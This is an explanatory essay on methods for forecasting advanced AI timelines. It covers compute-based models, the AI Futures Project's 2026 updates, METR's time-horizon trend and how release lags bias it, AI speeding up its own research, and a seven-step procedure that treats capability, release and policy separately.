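The simplest method is to measure how fast AI has been improving and assume it will continue at that rate. The past rate reflects both how hard the problems were and how much companies spent on them, so the forecaster doesn't have to separate the two. But the trend can't show what would happen if spending fell. If the data come only from released models, the trend also depends on when companies chose to release them.

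Other forecasters model compute and methods separately. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, partly by comparing AI models with the human brain. Somebody can afford to train it when

*spending × operations per dollar ≥ operations required*

Companies decide how much to spend, chip technology determines how many operations a dollar buys, and better methods reduce the number of operations required. In 2022, Cotra moved her central estimate for advanced AI from about 2050 to about 2040. The original date now looks late partly because she expected better methods to halve the compute required only every two to three years. The sixfold yearly saving that Ho and colleagues found would halve it in under five months, although they measured existing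 models, not the far more capable AI she had in mind.

The AI Futures Project's model is similar but also lets AI speed up the research that improves it. One of its milestones is the *automated coder*, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to forecast this milestone from how much faster AI makes programmers. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that AI made them twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the extra speed doubled every three and a half months, the date would be November 2027.

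Forecasters can also ask experts. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests many researchers had no settled view. Grace and colleagues also told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, so the forecasts leave out both pauses and release lags.

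### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project published its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on November 10, 2026. The forecast focuses on a *superhuman AI researcher*, which roughly means AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters all think this will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They put the chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

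These dates are much earlier than the same forecasters' previous ones. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had already moved their forecasts earlier in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Eli Lifland says his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

| Forecast | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | AI that could transform the economy | About 2050 |
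| Cotra, 2022 | The same | About 2040 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

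The November change was mainly due to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%.

They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. The methods agree fairly well, but several use the same evidence from Anthropic. In August Kokotajlo had been struck that three methods of dating the automated coder gave nearly the same answer, but the project's forecasts still moved by a year or more in November.

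Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI aims to have an AI that can advance deep learning and alignment research by March 2028.

The AI Futures Project's record is mixed. In August it judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario it had published the year before. In November it concluded that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings differ partly because the August figure combined several measures, including some unrelated to research speed.

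In August, the forecasters acknowledged that some of them had forecast what would happen if developers went as fast as they could, while others had allowed for a slowdown. Their forecasts now assume the fastest feasible pace, so anyone who expects binding rules or a fall in investment has to add the delay separately.

### Tasks that double in length every 3.6 months

The best-known trend in AI forecasting is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set with checkable answers.

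Forecasts of this trend have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but it hadn't slowed by November. In Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. Cotra soon thought this too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though METR measured it on different tasks.

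To find a model's horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and fits a curve for its chance of success as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It doesn't mean that a model succeeds half the time at every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

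The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain because few people have done them. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then used. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a model whose time horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

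The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, so an estimate of 3.6 months would stay between about 3.2 and 4 months. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The check couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also affect the doubling time.

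Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This probably matters less for recent models, which are already well past 30-minute tasks.

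The largest doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR used a small, biased sample of people and unrealistic tasks that a computer can score and where mistakes rarely matter much. METR has since tried some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

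OpenAI's own research gives a much shorter horizon. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours or less. In March they had completed only 23% of those tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Naam calculates that at 80% success, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

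The trend is still decent evidence that AI is improving quickly at well-defined technical work, but nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace programmers or researchers. In April Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one, at 80% reliability. At his estimate of one doubling every four months, that change alone brought his forecast forward by about six months.

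### What a release lag does to the trend

METR's trend covers public models, so it follows the public frontier. If the laboratory frontier doubles every 3.6 months, a release lag of *d* months makes the best hidden model's horizon longer than the best public one's by a factor of

*2^(d / 3.6)*

With a lag of two months, horizons inside the laboratory are about 1.5 times as long as those of public models, and with a lag of four months, about 2.2 times. If the lag stays the same, public horizons still double every 3.6 months. If it grows from two months to four over a year, the public receives only ten months of laboratory progress in that time, so public horizons double every 4.3 months. They grow about sevenfold that year, while those inside the laboratory grow tenfold. A forecaster who saw only public models might conclude that research had slowed.

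Forecasters could also mistake a shorter release lag for faster progress. If the lag shrank from four months to two over a year, the public would receive fourteen months of progress in that year, and the doubling time would seem to fall to 3.1 months.

However, changes in the release lag can't explain much of the long-run acceleration. METR's doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025. To cut it to 3.6 months through quicker releases alone, companies would have had to shorten their lag by about eleven months every year. Few of them had that much delay to remove, so the research itself must have sped up.

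The strongest American models usually have a lag of one to four months, so a public horizon of 27 hours implies a hidden one of roughly 33 to 58 hours. That range is no wider than the uncertainty in the measurement. A 2.3-fold error in the estimates of how long tasks take people has about the same effect as a four-month lag, so outsiders can't work out the lag from horizons alone and need dates or scores from inside the companies.

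Such information has become more common. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that METR examined and that finished training between July and October 2026. OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss also includes an unreleased model, which Mowshowitz notes is a further clear improvement on GPT-6.2.

### Jumps and lasting changes of speed

AI Impacts' counts of jumps in other technologies are a poor basis for estimating how likely AI is to leap ahead of its trend. The counts come from technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and they depend heavily on the measure used. For example, a new AI model might double the time horizon METR measures but hardly change how much useful work a customer gets from it.

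The ten-year threshold is also far too high for a trend this fast. Horizons could become a thousand times longer overnight without counting as a ten-year jump, so the rarity of such jumps in history is not very reassuring. The record is more useful as a warning that sudden progress happens and sometimes starts a faster trend.

A forecaster has to treat a one-off jump differently from a lasting change in the rate of progress. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the current rate, and a company releases a model four months ahead of the trend. If the jump is a one-off, the milestone moves four months closer. If progress continues at twice the old rate, the milestone comes about two years sooner. A forecaster can't tell which has happened from that model alone.

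The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 seems to have been a lasting change, though Epoch AI warns that it may apply mainly to tasks with checkable answers. Claude Mythos was harder to interpret, because the clearest evidence against a one-off jump came from unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Forecasters who used only public models would have had to wait months for this evidence.

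### When AI helps with the research

If AI speeds up its own development, extending the old trend gives a date that is too late. A milestone that is four years away on the old trend would take two years at twice the old speed. If the speed started at twice the old rate and doubled every year, it would take about 15 months.

This kind of feedback also changes how much a company's decisions matter. Suppose a cut in spending slows every stage of the work by a quarter. Without AI assistance, the four years become five years and four months, a delay of 16 months. In the case that takes 15 months, the same cut adds only five months. A release lag matters more, however, because the unreleased models improve more during the lag. At double speed, a four-month lag hides eight months of progress at the old rate.

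The current speed is therefore the most important number, and it is very uncertain. At a constant speed within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, the milestone could take from 16 months to just over three years. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the yearly rise in Anthropic's test scores went from about 15 points to 29, but that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caution that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic removed.

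Anthropic may also be unusual. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's version of the capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's researchers also said that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models. One thought he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

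Forecasters call the ability to choose research well *research taste*. If AI acquires it soon, the dates in 2027 are plausible. If AI becomes very good at carrying out research but stays poor at choosing it, people will remain the main limit on progress, which will speed up less.

### A procedure

A forecast can handle these problems by treating capability, release and policy separately. For example, a forecast about a superhuman AI researcher could start from December 2026.

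1. Name the event. A company might build this AI, sell it to the public, or see it come into wide use, and those dates could be far apart. Mowshowitz also separates the building of a system from its effects on the physical world and from the point at which people can no longer change course. For questions about safety, the date of building usually matters most, because staff can use the AI before anyone else.

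2. Forecast capability first, assuming that companies carry on as they are. Use several methods and, where possible, data from inside the laboratories. Suppose the central estimate is October 2027, ten months away.

3. Add a release lag if the event is public release. One to four months would give November 2027 to February 2028. Allow separately for the chance that the company never sells this AI and only uses it for its own research. Wide use needs its own forecast, since adoption can take years.

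4. Work out a case in which investment falls. If the growth of training compute halves but methods keep improving, Ho and colleagues' figures turn ten months into about 13. If all progress depends on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, ten months become 20. Companies have already bought or ordered many of the chips they will use in 2027, so a fall in spending would probably take a while to have its full effect.

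5. Work out another case for binding rules, and check which frontier they affect. A rule that delays only public release adds to the lag and leaves the October date alone. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before internal use would move October to about December, by Lifland's estimate. A complete halt to research would add roughly its own length.

6. Give each case a probability. Suppose the chance of building this AI by the end of 2027 is 55% if nothing changes, 35% if investment falls and 40% under binding rules. If those cases have probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, the overall chance is about 50%.

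7. Decide in advance what would change the estimate. If METR's trend continues, the best public horizon should reach about 108 hours by late June 2027. A result near 73 hours could mean slower research, or only that the release lag had grown by two months, and internal dates would help to tell which. AI-designed tests that METR's staff found useful would be a reason to bring the date forward. If OpenAI's agents stopped improving on its own research tasks, that would be a reason to move it back.
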